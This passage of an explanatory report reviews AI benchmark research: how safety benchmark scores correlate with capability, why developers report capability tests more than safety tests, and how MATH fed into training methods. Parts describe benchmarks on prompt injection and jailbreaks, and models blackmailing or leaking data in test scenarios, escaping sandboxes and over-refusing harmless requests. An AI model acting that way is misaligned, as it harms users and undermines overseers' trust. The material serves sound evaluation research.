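The high correlations hardly changed between the two versions, but the correlation for BBQ Ambiguous moved by 66 points and switched sign. The correlation for MACHIAVELLI also switched sign. Differences in scoring may explain some of these changes. Ren and colleagues classify BBQ Ambiguous as weakly correlated in both versions, which is fair. But the two versions give opposite results on whether better models tend to be more or less biased, which a developer would want to know.

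Small correlations are also uncertain because the sample is small. A standard approximation converts a correlation $\rho$ to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(\rho)$, which has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}$$

With 26 models, the standard error of a Fisher-transformed correlation is about 0.21. The 95 per cent interval for ETHICS's correlation with capabilities runs from about 63 to 92 per cent, so the correlation is high even at the bottom of the range. For Discrim-Eval, the interval runs from about −8 to 64 per cent. Its estimated correlation is below the paper's 40 per cent threshold for a low correlation, but the interval extends well above that threshold, so the true correlation may not be low. The true uncertainty is probably greater for both benchmarks, because the approximation treats the models as independent and several come from the same families.

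### Four tests of AI agents

In July 2026, Youting Wang and four other independent researchers published *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which examines whether any of four agent-safety benchmarks can stand in for another. In R-Judge, a model reads a record of an AI agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. In the other three, the model acts as the agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, while AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks when asked.

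Wang and colleagues ran the official code on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. They measured capability with 500 MMLU questions and GPQA Diamond. Not every model could complete every test, so the main comparison between benchmarks covers 18 models and leaves out AgentDojo, which they ran on only five.

Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends heavily on how the same answers are scored. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its warnings that are correct (precision). F1 had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, but specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels safe, had a correlation of only +0.16.

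F1 also rewards a model that makes no distinctions at all. In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, and 52.7 per cent of its warnings would be correct, so it would score

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

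Specificity has the opposite fault, since a program that always answered "harmless" would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives either program only 0.5, and its correlation with MMLU was +0.71. So the fairest of the three scores is closely correlated with capability, and choosing specificity for its low correlation would have meant choosing a worse test.

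AgentHarm gives a high safety score to any model that doesn't complete the harmful task, including one that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, at 0.89, but it had the worst specificity on R-Judge and one of the worst scores on InjecAgent. Perhaps it refused more often than the others, but it may have been too weak an agent to complete many of the harmful tasks.

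Wang and colleagues also show how misleading a small sample can be. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the final figure is unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer they leave out.

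The correlation between capability and safe behaviour also weakened when Wang and colleagues added newer models. Among 21 models, it was −0.44, with more capable models more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Across 40 models, it was −0.16. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true relationship may not have changed.

A model's developer seems to matter more. Among models with similar capability scores, safety differed considerably between developers. The effect sizes were 0.34 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks, on a scale where 0 means the developer makes no difference and 1 means it accounts for all the remaining variation. Wang and colleagues don't claim that developers' choices caused these differences, and each developer contributed only a few models. Still, the differences are consistent with safety training having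 effects that capability alone does not.

The 2024 paper calls all its analyses exploratory, because the researchers planned later stages after seeing earlier results and nobody independently recorded their predictions in advance. The researchers also ran each model only once per benchmark.

*PropensityBench* found almost no correlation between capability and safe conduct, and it shows a similar contrast between developers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the highest-rated models for general quality but also one of the most prone to unsafe choices. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but made such choices much less often than most of the models rated above it.

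### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai and colleagues ran a broader study, testing 53 open and closed chat models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They removed four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, ethics or refusal, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in a similar order.

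Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed strongly with each other, but safety benchmarks often did not. For bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several different things.

They also found partial support for Ren and colleagues. Benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative, as it is for WMDP, so more capable models scored as less safe.

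The evidence on ethics is particularly strong because it extends to individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared two statistical models. In one, an AI model has a single ability covering both tests, and in the other it has a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which statistical model predicted them better, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

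Assuming that two capability benchmarks measure separate abilities improved the predictions by an average of only 0.012. The improvement was also 0.012 when an ethics benchmark was paired with a capability benchmark, so the answers gave little reason to treat moral knowledge as a separate ability. The improvement was larger, at 0.062, when tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were paired with tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

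Their results for BBQ accuracy agree with the earlier finding about its reading questions. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

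Desai and colleagues also raise the possibility, which the 2024 analysis did not test, that benchmarks with the same answer format tend to agree whatever they are about. Across pairs of benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

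Answer format could account for part of what Ren and colleagues found. MMLU is multiple choice, as are GPQA and the standard version of TruthfulQA, which both track capability closely. Jailbreak tests require written replies, and their correlations with capability are low or negative. But format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also uses written replies and has a high correlation, while the ambiguous part of BBQ is multiple choice and has a low one.

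The new study also helps to answer the objection that the 2024 sample is out of date. Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses on 27 models released before October 2024 and on 26 released after it, and their findings held in both groups. They did not recalculate Ren and colleagues' figures for individual benchmarks, so their results support the general pattern more than any particular number.

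### Which findings survive

The finding about moral knowledge has held up best. ETHICS scores correlated with capability in both versions of the 2024 paper, and Desai and colleagues found the same pattern for ethics benchmarks among newer models. The warning about BBQ's reading questions also stands and matters more now that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result a developer publishes.

There is good evidence that many safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability, but the proportion is less certain. The estimate of around half covers only the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues happened to choose, and some of them are so close to the 40 per cent threshold that using a few different models could move them across it.

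In later tests, more capable models have also not reliably behaved better. The stronger claim that they behave worse has less support. *PropensityBench* found almost no relationship between capability and conduct, and the negative relationship Wang and colleagues found in their first set of models weakened when they added more models.

Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report a capabilities correlation. That is still sound advice if the figure comes with a list of the models, the scoring rule and a margin of error. Their advice on which problems researchers can leave to ordinary progress needs more caution, because it depends on the correlations holding in future models, and they don't claim this will happen.

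## Why were the capability tests taken up more than the safety tools?

The best-supported explanation is that capability scores help developers sell their models. Developers also like to use private safety tests that fit their own policies, but this doesn't explain why they leave out public tests that cost little to run. The table lists seven possible explanations, from best to worst supported, with a prediction that follows from each.

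| Explanation | Prediction | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A capability score sells a product | Developers promote results that customers care about, and report others mainly when a rule calls for it | Strongest, from executives' statements and interviews with developers |
| Developers prefer internal tests that fit their own policies | A company that skips a public safety benchmark has its own test of the same thing | Good, but the motive is unclear |
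| A hard test leaves room for visible gains | Developers replace a test once the best models score near the top | Partial: explains which tests last better than it explains the gap |
| Safety benchmarks disagree, so none became the standard | A standard test emerges where benchmarks agree with one another | Weak, though the large number of tests may matter |
| A poor safety score brings bad press or legal exposure | Unpublished scores are worse than published ones | Conjecture |
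| Safety depends on context and attackers adapt, so fixed tests age | Developers avoid bias tests, which depend on context, and old jailbreak tests | Mostly contradicted |
| Questions with one right answer are cheap to run and hard to dispute | A safety test in that format does as well as MMLU | Contradicted as a main cause |

### MMLU and ETHICS

MMLU and ETHICS are similar enough for a rough controlled comparison. They came out a month apart in 2020, and both appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Five of the seven authors on each paper are the same: Hendrycks, Collin Burns, Steven Basart, Song and Steinhardt. Both datasets are free, and a program can mark the answers. Ren and colleagues found that the two also track general capability about equally well.

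Only MMLU became a standard. Desai and colleagues, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked which of 56 benchmarks developers had used in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Developers reported MMLU or MMLU-Pro results for eight of the releases and ETHICS results for none, although ETHICS was among the 56.

A test therefore doesn't become popular just because it is cheap to run and has clear answers, or because its scores rise automatically as models become more capable. Developers don't insist on undisputed answers either, since they report their scores on Humanity's Last Exam in launch announcements even though experts dispute many of its answers.

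Computing costs can't explain much of the gap. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on H200s, a high-end AI chip, to collect data on 53 models, using at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains frontier models.

Some safety tests do cost more to mark. HarmBench and several other refusal tests need a second language model to judge the replies, and the judge that a test's creators specified may no longer be available. But the choice of judge may matter less than expected. When Desai and colleagues re-marked four such tests with a different judge, the tests' main statistics changed by at most 0.06.

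Engineering time is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic's October 2023 post *Evaluating AI systems* describes how the company chose the bias benchmark BBQ. Staff could not find a working open-source version, and they spent months implementing the benchmark and comparing it with similar tests. BBQ was not easy to adopt even though it is multiple choice, like MMLU. Despite the work involved, Anthropic still reported BBQ results for two models released in February 2026.

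Developers may also avoid ETHICS because moral questions are more open to dispute than medical ones, and a company that published an ethics score would have to say whose ethics it meant. MMLU provides a partial test of this idea because its moral scenarios section reuses questions from ETHICS, and developers have reported their models' answers to those questions for years without apparent difficulty. However, moral scenarios are only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, and a separate ethics score would attract far more attention.

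Two other differences probably helped MMLU. It covers subjects such as law and medicine, in which customers might pay for a model's help. It also came with an estimated score for human experts, which gave developers something to beat. ETHICS has no such target, because its answers are ordinary people's judgments. One pair of tests can't show which of these differences mattered most.

### What sells a model

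Chief executives have quoted MMLU scores to the public. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reports that in December 2023 Google's chief executive said a version of Gemini had scored 90.0 per cent, making it "the first model to outperform human experts" on the test. That claim depended on Gemini scoring 0.2 points above Hendrycks and colleagues' rough estimate of the expert score. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon said publicly that the latest Llama was "already around 82 MMLU".

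Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people choosing a model commonly rely on its developer's published results, partly because this saves them from running tests themselves. A company that leaves out a popular capability score makes its model harder to compare with a rival's.

Reuel and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence about developers' motives. They examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, covering bias, privacy, environmental effects and four other social impacts. They then interviewed model developers about what they report and why. Only the developer can reliably provide some information, such as where the training data came from, what the model cost and how the company treats its content moderators. The interviews showed that companies give such disclosures low priority unless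 they help win users for the product or meet a legal or regulatory requirement.

Those answers were about data, labour, costs and infrastructure, so they are only indirect evidence about safety benchmarks. But the same motives would explain why developers report some of the group's safety tools more than others. They report WMDP and the VCT most, and companies use both in their written risk policies. These policies are the companies' own rules rather than laws, but they still require someone to produce a result, and none of them requires an ETHICS score.

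The commercial explanation also fits the decline in bias reporting that Reuel and colleagues found. They describe developers' reporting on social impacts as sparse and often superficial, and say outside researchers cover bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously. If bias tests were simply too difficult, outside researchers would presumably struggle with them too.

Public leaderboards add to the pressure because the main ones mostly test capability. A developer can expect to move up a well-known ranking by improving its model's coding, but usually not by reducing its bias. Stanford HAI attributes the focus on capability partly to the difficulty of scoring qualities such as fairness for every use, since a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic.

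A safeguard can even lower a model's place on a leaderboard. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports independent tests of Claude Fable 5, which refuses some requests and can pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the questions but scored 53 per cent, the highest result at the time. It also came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when Opus 4.8's answers counted towards its score. But its standing dropped significantly on tests that counted refusals as failures.

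Leaderboards probably both lead developers to concentrate on capability and reflect what developers and customers already want. Some leaderboards reward other qualities. For example, Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test of factual reliability that deducts marks for wrong answers but not for unanswered questions, so a model can improve its position by declining to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

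### Safety scores that rise with capability

If developers want visible gains, they are likely to prefer safety tests on which each new model outscores the last. The bias benchmark BBQ allows an unusually clean comparison because its two halves have the same creators and format, but scores on only one half rise with capability.

Half of the questions in BBQ are ambiguous. For example, a model might read about an old man and a young man trying to use a phone app, then have to answer who found it difficult. The passage doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be determined, and a model that picks the old man may be relying on a stereotype. The other half, included for comparison, adds a sentence that gives the answer, so the model only has to read it.

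Scores on the disambiguated half correlate with capability (76.8 per cent, against −37.3 for the ambiguous half). Google DeepMind presented the disambiguated half as a safety metric in its 2024 report on Gemma, a family of open models. Ren and colleagues object to that label, but they do not claim that the company left out the other half. The example shows that a flattering score can be reported as a safety result, but not that Google chose it because it was flattering.

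More recent reporting shows a similar pattern. BBQ produces both an accuracy score and a bias score, and Desai and colleagues say that developers report accuracy more often. The accuracy score appears in three of the 11 releases they studied: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, it was the only bias benchmark reported. Since BBQ accuracy largely tracks reasoning ability, these companies can expect it to improve without any work on bias.

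TruthfulQA, which also tracks capability closely, was once widely used. Ren and colleagues give the example of a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers that used it in experiments on truthfulness. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the safety datasets that researchers had published and those that developers used when releasing models. Of the 29 releases it examined, 16 reported any safety evaluation. TruthfulQA appeared in 8 of those 16, often as a test of capability, and BBQ appeared in 6 of the 29.

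By April 2025, developers had largely stopped reporting TruthfulQA at their biggest launches. Desai and colleagues looked for it and found it in none of the 11 releases they reviewed. The two reviews cover different kinds of release, so the fall from 8 of 16 releases to none of 11 probably overstates the change, but they do suggest that major developers stopped reporting it at launch in 2024 or early 2025.

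Developers seem to have moved on from TruthfulQA to harder tests of the same general ability. Stanford HAI's list of safety and responsibility benchmarks includes SimpleQA, a 2024 test of factual accuracy, but not TruthfulQA. Models still have plenty of room to improve on newer tests such as AA-Omniscience, where the hallucination rates of 26 models ranged from 22 to 94 per cent. This would repeat developers' move from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam, but no developer has confirmed that it dropped TruthfulQA because it wanted a harder test.

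The same thing has happened with tests of dangerous knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but they soon surpassed the experts and approached perfect scores. Of the three tests Epoch AI examined closely, only the VCT still left models much room to improve, and it is also the one that appears in Anthropic's recent system cards.

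Room for improvement helps to explain which tests developers keep using, but is much less useful for explaining why they favour capability tests over safety tests. MASK had plenty of room when xAI reported that Grok 4.1 lied in nearly half of cases, yet most developers have not adopted it. Conversely, most of the 11 releases still included MMLU or MMLU-Pro well after the best models had passed 90 per cent on MMLU. Once every developer reports a test, leaving it out may look worse than publishing a score that no longer stands out.

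### Tests that fit a company's own policies

Developers often create their own safety tests. Of the 16 releases in Röttger and colleagues' review that reported any safety evaluation, 11 used undisclosed proprietary data. More recent examples include xAI's private set of refusal prompts and Anthropic's scenarios in which a model can break out of a sandbox.

In Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing*, an interview from before models had saturated MMLU, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said he knew of no test that combined room for improvement, scores that reflected a model's usefulness to real users, and comparable results from other companies. Anthropic therefore ran both public benchmarks, which were often far removed from real use, and internal evaluations. Bowman was unlikely to be prejudiced against public tests, since he co-wrote BBQ, GPQA and QuALITY.

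Internal tests have another advantage for safety, because companies disagree about how a model should behave. Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed about politics and has trained it on traits such as presenting information without pushing people to change their minds. It built its test of political bias to measure whether Claude meets those aims, then used the test on rival models too. A rival model developed with different aims could score poorly while behaving as its developer intended.

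Refusals raise the same problem. A model that refuses too little may help someone cause harm, but refusing too much makes it annoying and less useful. Across the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested, scores on tests of refusal had an average correlation of −0.42 with scores on tests of over-refusal, which measure whether a model turns down harmless requests. A company that reports only refusal scores leaves out over-refusal, and each company will choose its own balance between refusing too little and too much.

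If this is why developers write their own tests, they should be more willing to adopt shared tests on subjects where their policies make no difference. The uptake of the group's tools fits this explanation quite well. A virology question has the same correct answer at every company, and WMDP and the VCT are the group's most influential safety tests. HarmBench depends on what help a company considers acceptable, and few major developers report it. MASK fits less neatly because two companies adopted it, although xAI later rewrote the scoring because it disagreed about whether playing a role counts as lying.

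A preference for internal tests still doesn't explain the whole gap. Developers also have internal capability tests, yet they publish results on public ones. They could do the same for safety with little extra effort. A private test also lets a company avoid an unflattering comparison with its rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company chose it for that reason or because it wanted a better test.

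### Too many safety tests

Röttger and colleagues found 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, 59 of them published in 2024. The work was spread across 156 organisations, 101 of which had contributed to only one dataset. Developers used a small fraction of the available datasets, and Röttger and colleagues describe the developers' choices as "highly idiosyncratic".

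Safety tests also give conflicting rankings of which models are safest. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.29 higher than between safety benchmarks. Among models released from October 2024 onwards, the difference was 0.38. A developer would have trouble finding one representative test of bias or refusal to report.

But developers evidently don't need benchmarks to agree before favoring one. Bias benchmarks disagree especially badly. A model's gender bias score on one benchmark predicts its racial bias score on the same benchmark better than it predicts its gender bias score on another. Yet BBQ is close to a standard test for bias, and developers report it more often than any other bias benchmark in the sample.

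The number of safety tests may matter more than the disagreement between them. A score is most useful to customers when rival developers report the same test, so each developer has a reason to choose the tests that others report. MMLU benefited from this early on. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) relied on the same kind of convergence to find the capability tests that matter to developers. It collected benchmarks from the headline tables of five 2026 reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and treated a test as important evidence of capability if several of these developers had chosen it. There were well over a hundred safety datasets and no early leader, so developers could easily have failed to converge on one. This explanation is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that any developer chose not to report a safety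 test because its rivals had not adopted it.

### Do safety tests age faster?

A fixed set of jailbreak prompts loses value once developers have trained their models to resist them, because attackers will write new ones. This doesn't always deter developers from using old jailbreak tests. StrongREJECT came out in February 2024, the same month as HarmBench. OpenAI reported StrongREJECT results for GPT-5.2, and xAI added the test for Grok 4.6 in August 2026, two and a half years after its release.

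Capability tests also become outdated. Developers have responded by adopting harder or newer ones, and safety researchers could update jailbreak tests similarly.

The fact that some tests' results depend on context doesn't explain developers' choices well either. Stanford HAI notes that jailbreak resistance is easier to score consistently across models than fairness. If that drove developers' choices, they would report jailbreak tests more often than bias tests. But of the 11 releases Desai and colleagues examined, three reported BBQ, a bias test, and none reported HarmBench, a jailbreak test. The comparison is imperfect because their sample didn't include StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test, but it gives no sign that developers avoid a test because its results depend on context.

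### Bad press and selective reporting

Developers have a reason to keep bad safety scores private. The best example is xAI, which published a limit on dishonesty and its models' scores on MASK, and received criticism it would have avoided by publishing neither. xAI later switched to a more lenient version of the test, but it gave a reasonable argument for the change, and there is no evidence that embarrassment was the motive.

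Bad press about safety often has nothing to do with benchmarks. When Grok produced antisemitic messages in July 2025, users shared screenshots, and the backlash began within hours. Keeping safety scores private would not have protected xAI from the backlash.

There is even less evidence on legal exposure. Reuel and colleagues suggest that some forms of documentation were never widely adopted because developers feared revealing that they might have used training data unlawfully, a concern about data rather than test results. Their interviews also indicate that legal requirements can encourage disclosure, since developers gave more priority to information they needed for compliance.

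There is more research on selective reporting of capability scores, but its results are mixed. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes two troubling cases. In one, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In the other, OpenAI promoted its o3 model with results on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test that it had secretly funded. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the test.

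*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested more generally whether developers tuned their models for the benchmarks they reported, or published only good results. If they did either, their models should look stronger on those benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks for which a frontier developer had published at least one score and once from those for which none had. They also split the benchmarks at random to see how large a difference could arise by chance. They found no statistically significant evidence of tuning or strategic reporting.

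That result doesn't rule out selective reporting by individual companies. One published score from any frontier developer was enough to put a benchmark in the first group, so the average could hide a single company's selectivity. The method is also designed to detect inflated capability, whereas the concern with safety is that developers leave out bad results.

Developers may have innocent reasons for leaving details out of their reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers differed considerably in how much they disclosed about chemical and biological tests. It suggests that some may not have thought a detail important, or may have faced a practical obstacle to including it. They may have withheld sample questions because they worried that publishing them could compromise security.

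Outsiders could run the missing tests to check whether developers hide poor safety scores. Desai and colleagues have already released scores for their 53 models on all 56 benchmarks, whether or not the developers published their own. Researchers could use these scores to check whether models with unpublished safety results do worse on safety than similarly capable models whose developers published theirs. If they do no worse, fear of bad publicity is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

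## Did the capability tests speed up AI progress?

MATH very probably helped researchers build models that are better at mathematics, because they used its problems to train models as well as to test them. Its effect on overall AI progress is much harder to judge, since developers had other tests and were also training with more data and computing power each year. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam gave developers far less to train on, so any effect they had was less direct.

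### How a test can advance capability

A benchmark can speed up AI progress by giving developers a target, supplying training data, helping developers choose between training recipes, or attracting money and attention. It can do this even if its creators don't want faster progress.

Benchmarks become targets partly because researchers need good scores to get credit for new ideas. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best score on a relevant benchmark. Moritz Hardt says in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the field has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards. His chief example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that companies competed to classify in the 2010s. He considers it inseparable from that decade's advances in deep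 learning, but he admits that this is an observation made in hindsight, and nobody can rerun the decade without ImageNet.

A test can also help researchers choose between ways of building a model, even if nobody cares about the scores. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of things like frogs, trucks and ships. Researchers often tried out network designs on it using little compute, then built larger versions of the best ones for ImageNet. This worked because models rank in largely the same order on both tests.

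The evidence that benchmark scores attract investment is mostly anecdotal. It includes chief executives' public claims about MMLU and Hardt's example of reasoning results that shook stock markets, apparently those of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Ren and colleagues say that widely used benchmarks affect where funding and other resources go, but neither they nor Hardt estimate how much investment follows a good score. If scores bring in investment, developers can spend it on chips, so part of a benchmark's effect would look like ordinary growth in computing power.

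### MATH as training material

MATH came with a lot of material for improving models' scores. Besides the 7,500 training problems with worked solutions, Hendrycks and colleagues released AMPS, a 23-gigabyte collection of more basic exercises. AMPS has over 100,000 problems from Khan Academy, a free teaching site, and about 5 million that the researchers generated with 100 scripts in Mathematica, a mathematics program. They hoped AMPS would let future models learn nearly all of school mathematics.

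"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that the AMPS training set raised accuracy about as much as making a model 130 times larger. A 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained on both AMPS and MATH scored 5.4 per cent on MATH, while a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained on MATH alone scored 5.2 per cent. The comparison makes the gain look larger than it was, because model size had little effect on MATH scores at the time. Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger added only 1.5 points.

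The worked solutions also helped slightly. The largest GPT-2 scored 6.9 per cent when its training included them and 6.3 per cent when it was trained only on final answers. When it wrote out its own solution before answering, its score fell to 5.3 per cent, probably because early mistakes led to errors in later steps. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that models would benefit from writing out their working once they became more reliable, and that MATH's solutions could teach them how.

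The MATH researchers called for new algorithms, which showed that they wanted progress on the benchmark. They wrote that a model scoring 40 per cent would be impressive but would have "ramifications for cheating on homework".

Google researchers passed that mark 15 months later. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6 per cent on MATH, compared with 8.8 per cent for PaLM. When the researchers had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 50.3 per cent. The previous best published score was 6.9 per cent.

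Minerva learned its mathematics mainly from other sources. The researchers showed it four solved problems from MATH's training set as examples before each test question, but they did not train the model on the set. When they separately tried training on it, Minerva's score did not improve, although PaLM's improved significantly. They concluded that this kind of training adds less once a model has learned from a large and varied collection of mathematics. They also searched Minerva's web data for copies of 100 problems on which its correct answers were most consistent, and found none. MATH was therefore useful to Google as a target and a measure of progress, but other data could replace it for training.

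### OpenAI's step-by-step labels

OpenAI trained on MATH much more heavily, in research on models that reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues had checked a sample of correct answers from a mid-sized Minerva model and estimated that 8 per cent relied on faulty reasoning, rising to 30 per cent for the hardest problems. A developer that rewards a model only for correct answers will also reward the faulty reasoning behind some of them.

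Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested an alternative called process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a solution. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, and people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of them as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers used these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate the probability $p$ that each step is correct. The score for a solution with $n$ steps is the product of those probabilities:

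$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

For example, ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give 0.18. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. At test time, the first model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose the one with the highest score.

Process supervision solved 78.2 per cent of a sample of MATH's test problems. It did better than a reward model trained only on final answers and than taking the most common answer, as Google had done with Minerva. It also did better on more than 200 questions from science and mathematics exams that came out too late to be in the models' original training data. It got 72.9 per cent of these right, compared with 63.8 per cent for feedback on final answers and 61.3 per cent for the most common answer.

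OpenAI turned most of the MATH benchmark into training material. Lightman and colleagues worried that a model would learn the 7,500 training problems too closely, so they added 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems to the training set and kept only 500 for testing, which became MATH-500. They thanked Hendrycks, among others, for feedback, and one of them, John Schulman, had earlier written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with him. They also presented process supervision as a safety method because it rewards reasoning that people endorse.

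The score of 78.2 per cent doesn't show how much MATH contributed, because the researchers had started from GPT-4 and trained it on about 1.5 billion tokens of other mathematical material. MATH more clearly helped them choose between training methods. In an experiment with smaller models, they trained reward models on the same solutions and changed only the kind of feedback. Feedback on steps gave better results at every amount of data they tried. MATH suited this experiment because its problems were hard enough to show a difference between the methods and a program could mark the final answers.

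### From labels to reinforcement learning

OpenAI published the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) counts it among the first large sets of human feedback on individual steps of reasoning. *OpenR* (2024), which describes an open-source framework for building reasoning models, combined PRM800K with two other datasets to train a step-checking model. Work that started with MATH therefore spread beyond OpenAI, but because OpenR used several datasets, it is hard to say what PRM800K added.

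Lightman and colleagues had not used their reward model to improve the model that wrote the solutions, but they called reinforcement learning "a natural next step". A simpler form of reinforcement learning needs no labels on the steps of a solution. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek made the approach famous with R1 in January 2025, and other groups soon tried to reproduce it openly.

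MATH fits this method well because it has thousands of difficult problems with answers that a program can check. But that alone doesn't show how much MATH contributed to R1 or its successors, because developers can also get checkable problems from other competitions, from programs that generate exercises, or from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

By late 2026, researchers were using MATH mostly for testing again. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) used it to study how ten model configurations reason when they can write only a limited number of tokens. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked all 1,535 of its training tasks for overlap with MATH-500 and other tests. Such checks can keep test questions out of training, but they don't stop developers from training on similar problems.

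### MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark can influence what developers train on even if it comes with very little training data. *Skill-Mix* (2023) describes "cramming for the leaderboard", in which a developer trains a model on material that resembles a popular test. A strong model can generate large amounts of this material from a few sample questions. MMLU is especially easy to cram for because its questions come from human exams, and models also train on textbooks and course materials.

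Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied a broader version of this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it legitimate for developers to use knowledge of a test when training a model, as long as the model isn't trained on the test questions. But this makes models hard to compare, because some have had more preparation than others. They propose giving every model the same extra training on the type of task in the test before comparing scores.

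This preparation made a large difference on MMLU. Newer models appeared to score higher than older ones for the same amount of computing power. A chart from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows that once all the models had the same preparation, scores rose with computing power at the same rate in both groups. The newer models' advantage therefore seems to have come from better preparation for this kind of test, not from more efficient training in general.

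That result supports the idea that tests influence training but also suggests that the effect on general capability can be small. It doesn't prove that developers were aiming at MMLU in particular, since they might have added exam-style questions for other reasons. Some of the preparation was probably useful beyond the test, because customers also ask models factual questions.

Humanity's Last Exam is even less useful for training. Its questions mostly cover unrelated specialist subjects, so a model that memorised the answer about the hummingbird's tendons would learn little that helped elsewhere. By contrast, many of MATH's problems require techniques that work on other problems. If Humanity's Last Exam has advanced capability, it has probably done so by giving developers a hard target and a score to publicise.

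### Would other tests have done the same?

Developers would have found other tests if Hendrycks's group had not written any. GSM8K came out in October 2021, seven months after MATH. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, had more than 200 tasks, compared with MMLU's 57 subjects. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) used both BIG-bench and MMLU to study how skills appear as models grow. Many of the competition problems in MATH were already on a public website, where anyone could have collected them.

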